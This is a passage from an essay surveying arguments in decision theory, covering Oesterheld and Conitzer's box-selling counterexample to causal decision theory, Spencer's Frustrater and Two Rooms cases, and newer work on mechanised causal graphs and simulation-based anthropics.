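One defence is that a good causal decision theorist would be impossible to predict. He would have to be completely unpredictable, because the seller can adjust the prize. If she is right with a probability of 1/2 + ε, she makes a profit with any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). With 51 per cent accuracy, she could offer $2.02. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by predicting people's moves. Over about 2.2 million rounds, it had reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, she can predict its choices perfectly.

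Ratifiability doesn't help either, because none of the buyer's three options is ratifiable. If he is sure he will buy box 1, box 2 looks better, and vice versa. If he is sure he will decline, both boxes are probably full and he should buy one. Joyce's method of deliberation would leave him indifferent between the boxes, but he would still value each at 50 cents or more above its price, so he would buy one.

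If the buyer tosses a coin that the seller can't predict, he has a ratifiable option, which is to buy each box with a probability of one half. This earns him 50 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the seller may foresee that he will toss a coin, even if she can't predict how it will land. If she leaves both boxes empty whenever she expects a toss, he again has no ratifiable option. A defender of causal decision theory could insist that even the decision to toss must be unpredictable, but Oesterheld and Conitzer think one might then just as well reject all problems like Newcomb's.

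They are more hopeful about a version of CDT without precise credences. The buyer considers several probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 probably is. He then judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Both purchases look bad on this test, so he declines. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is $1,000 better on every distribution.

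Schwarz's tentative rule for unstable problems, which ranks states of mind by how well the agent expects to do in each, would yield the same advice. A buyer expects to lose nothing if he is sure he will decline, and 25 cents if he is sure he will buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't discuss this rule. They call their case "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT", and they need the word "orthodox" because some revised versions of CDT avoid the counterexample.

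### Paying to avoid a choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the story to make the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers the buyer the chance to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. He can't bind himself to refuse the boxes, and he foresees that on Tuesday he will follow CDT, buy one and lose 25 cents on average. So he pays, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a "Dutch book".

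CDT's defenders already accept that the theory's advice can change once an agent can no longer influence a predictor. But here the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the buyer can't influence it on either Monday or Tuesday. The only change is that he treats Tuesday's choice as an event to forecast on Monday and as up to him on Tuesday.

He could instead choose a policy for both days at once. He would then turn down Monday's offer, because buying nothing is always 20 cents better than paying to cancel, but he would still buy a box on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate another difficulty with policies. In their example, an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the policy she would have chosen on Thursday, she takes one box, because on Thursday she could still influence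 the scan. Without the peppermint, she would have had no earlier decision at which to choose a policy, and would take both boxes.

Academic philosophers have devised similar cases. Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, uses one called the Frustrater. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has already divided $100 between the boxes. She put it all in B if she expected the agent to take A, all in A if she expected B, and $50 in each if she expected the envelope. Under CDT, the expected values of the two boxes add up to $100 whatever the agent's credences, so at least one box is worth $50 or more and the envelope only $40. An agent who follows CDT therefore takes a box and probably finds it empty.

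Many people think she should take the envelope, but some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, are not persuaded. Spencer therefore looks for a principle that they would accept. According to his Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent prefers to face one decision rather than another if the first includes an option that she knows would pay a given sum and the second would pay less than that whatever she chose. He supports this with the idea that a rational agent never prefers to have fewer options.

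In his example, Room 1 pays $35 and Room 2 contains the Frustrater's game. The envelope in that game guarantees $40, so by the principle an agent should prefer Room 2. But an agent who knows that she always follows CDT foresees that she will choose a box and almost certainly get nothing, so she goes into Room 1. On one set of figures Spencer gives for a less reliable predictor, Room 2 is worth $26 to her, still less than the $35 in Room 1.

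Spencer thinks her mistake is being disposed to take a box in Room 2, because a perfectly rational agent never needs protection from her own later choices. He doesn't blame her for choosing Room 1, since she is right about what she would do in Room 2. A causal decision theorist might answer that the agent should evaluate whole sequences of acts, such as entering Room 2 and taking box A. She would then prefer Room 2. Spencer replies that at the door she can choose only a door. Valuing present and future acts in the same way would remove the conflict in this example, but it would not guarantee the principle in every case.

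Spencer doesn't think a sure loss is enough to refute CDT. He describes a problem based on one of Ahmed's. A transparent box contains $10. An opaque box contains $50 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and a $50 debt if the predictor expected her to take both. After choosing, but before looking, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

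| Choice, then bet | Opaque box has $50 | Opaque box has the debt |
|---|---|---|
| One box, prediction right | $75 | −$125 |
| One box, prediction wrong | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, prediction right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, prediction wrong | $135 | −$65 |

An agent who follows CDT will bet that the predictor was right, whatever she has chosen. If she starts with even credences about the box, taking one box is then worth −$25 to her and taking both −$15. She takes both and is certain to lose $15, though another sequence of choices would have guaranteed her $25. Spencer finds nothing irrational in this. Her earlier and later selves have different evidence about the box, so they are like two players in a prisoner's dilemma.

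This excuse doesn't work for Two Rooms, where both selves value everything in Room 2 above $35. It also doesn't work for the seller's Monday offer, because the buyer pays to cancel even though his two selves don't conflict. On both days, by his own credences about the boxes, at least one purchase is worth 50 cents or more, and cancelling costs 20 cents.

### "Cheating Death in Damascus"

Levinstein and Soares describe CDT more carefully than Yudkowsky and Soares did in 2017. *Cheating Death in Damascus* starts from dependency hypotheses and a formula like Gibbard and Harper's, then adopts Pearl's interventions to make the cases easier to present. A footnote gives a formula for an agent who is unsure which causal graph is correct. It weights each graph by her credence in it, which is essentially Stern's repair of the interventionist theory. Levinstein and Soares mention Spohn's one-boxing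 version as an exception to their claims about CDT, and they don't repeat the sentence about the decision function that Schwarz attacked.

They also concede that Newcomb's problem can't settle the matter, because people's intuitions about it are so divided. They rely mainly on cases where they expect more agreement, such as Ahmed's coin.

Levinstein doesn't accept FDT, as Adelstein's correction acknowledged, so his name on the paper shouldn't count as a philosopher's endorsement of the theory. But a specialist was willing to put his name to this case against CDT.

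The paper's most general counterexample is Death on Olympus, where climbers end up $500 better off than everyone else although climbing is causally dominated. An agent who refuses dominated options will never climb, however she deliberates, so the case applies to far more versions of CDT than the coin does. But a two-boxer can treat it as another Newcomb's problem, and Levinstein and Soares have just conceded that Newcomb's problem does not settle the dispute.

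The seller's boxes are a better test. Each purchase is no better than declining under at least one of the seller's three possible predictions, so a causal decision theorist can decline without choosing a dominated option. She can admit that the standard theory is wrong about the sale and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Andy Egan's 2007 counterexamples support FDT less than one might expect. In Murder Lesion, a brain lesion makes people both more willing to shoot a despot and certain to miss, and Egan thought that CDT irrationally recommended shooting. Levinstein and Soares argue that FDT can't handle the case until someone specifies how the lesion affects the agent's decision. In the version they work out, the lesion influences which built-in algorithm she has. With probability y, that algorithm makes her shoot or abstain automatically, whatever FDT recommends. When she does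 follow FDT, the chance of the lesion is still 20 per cent, so shooting keeps its initial value of 2. Over all cases, recommending that she shoot adds 2 − 2y, so FDT also recommends shooting.

So in this version FDT gives the advice that Egan objected to. Levinstein and Soares accept that people who shoot may do worse on average, but attribute this to factors outside the FDT agent's control. Causal decision theorists say much the same about the empty box in Newcomb's problem. In Egan's other case, about a button that kills all psychopaths, the FDT agent doesn't press, because Levinstein and Soares define a psychopath as someone disposed to do such things.

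### Separating two disagreements

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares decision theories without first arguing for one of them. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable, and a mechanised graph adds a node for the mechanism that determines how each variable responds to its causes. The agent's decision, D, therefore gets a second node, D̃, for her decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the decision rule to the mechanism behind the prediction, because the predictor studied what sort of agent she is.

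The three theories then use different formulas for expected utility, where U is utility and Obs is what the agent has observed:

- EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs]
- FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

FDT differs from CDT here in two ways. An FDT agent chooses a rule without using her observations, which MacDermott and colleagues call being "updateless". She also intervenes in a graph of logical dependence, where changing what her source code does also changes what every copy of it does. A theory can make either change without the other, so with the matching variants of EDT there are six theories.

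| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both | cooperate |
| CDT | both | both | defect |
| FDT that uses observations | one box | both | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

This is simpler than Garrabrant's list of eight combinations, and it shows that the disputes over transparent boxes and twins are separate. An agent can leave the $1,000 in a transparent box without accepting either EDT or logical dependence, but she needs one of them to cooperate with her twin.

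A causal decision theorist should hesitate over the row for updateless CDT. That agent takes one box because the graph lets her intervene on a decision rule that the predictor has already studied, and an ordinary causal decision theorist will say it is too late for that. Updateless CDT also differs from the policy version of CDT that Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss, although MacDermott and colleagues treat them as the same theory. The policy version starts from the agent's first actual decision, so an agent who follows it still buys a box from the seller, while an agent who could intervene on the rule that the seller had read would decline.

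MacDermott and colleagues also find an advantage for CDT. An experimenter could in principle learn what a CDT agent needs to know by randomly assigning acts to similar agents in a way that no predictor could have foreseen. FDT relies on the results of logical interventions, and nobody can yet say what experiment would reveal them. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's "epistemic problem" and suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

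### An agent who may be a simulation

Another approach leaves CDT's formula alone and changes the agent's beliefs. If a predictor works by simulating people, then an agent looking at the boxes might be the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start with an agent who gives each possibility a credence of one half. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. Under CDT one-boxing is therefore better by

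0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

With a less accurate predictor, she has to decide how likely she is to be the simulation. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, simulates her on tails, and fills the box at random on heads. It is then right 75 per cent of the time. There are two copies of her on tails and only one on heads. Some philosophers would keep her credence in tails at 1/2, which makes the probability that she is a simulation 1/4. Others would give each copy equal credence, which makes it 1/3. She takes one box either way, for an expected gain of $249,250 on the first view and about $332,667 on the second.

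Cooper and colleagues then consider other agents or predictors whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. They ask whether an agent who follows CDT, and has suitable beliefs about where she is, can arrive at the policy she would have chosen in advance using EDT. They prove that CDT can permit this policy whenever the dependence is differentiable.

CDT can permit the best policy without requiring it. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who is woken twice without remembering the first time and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. How often Theodora cooperates depends on how often Dorothea does. With the right beliefs, CDT permits Dorothea to cooperate about 88 per cent of the time, which is the best policy and is worth about 2.19 to her. But it also permits her never to cooperate, which is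 worth about 2.08, or to cooperate about 36 per cent of the time, which is worth about 1.68, the lowest value of any available policy.

CDT may not even permit the best policy if a tiny change in the agent's policy can abruptly change the others' behaviour. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one such problem, CDT rules out the best policy on any reasonable beliefs. To have reasonable beliefs, the agent must take seriously the chance that she is an exact copy of herself, and must give no credence to being in a situation that can't arise.

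The approach also needs a reason for the agent to think that she might be a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she should perhaps identify with any prediction that matches her choice, even if the predictor simulated nothing. Neal (2026), a statistician who defends CDT, ties the idea to actual simulation in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. Neal argues that only a simulation of the agent's thoughts could make predictions almost perfect. If a mind is conscious because of how it functions, the simulation would be conscious and couldn't tell that it wasn't the real person, so CDT would recommend taking one box. But a predictor who is merely good could sort people into categories and use statistics. CDT then recommends taking both boxes, which Neal thinks is correct.

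He supports this with an "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem. The predictor makes the same prediction for everyone, and fills the opaque box only if most of the population would take one box. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80 or 20 per cent. Suppose a participant thinks these equally likely and considers herself typical. On deciding to take one box, she should be 80 per cent confident that one-boxers are the majority:

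(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

EDT therefore seems to recommend one box. But either everyone finds the million or nobody does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the objection that two-boxers end up poorer doesn't apply. This is a good argument against EDT. Whether it also works against FDT depends on how far strangers' choices come from the same decision function as one's own, which FDT's supporters have no general way to determine.

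Making the predictor realistic, as Neal does, helps CDT in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't protect a CDT buyer from Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller, who doesn't need to simulate anyone. If she can use records of similar customers to guess slightly better than chance which box he will choose, she can set the prize so that he expects a profit but loses money on average.
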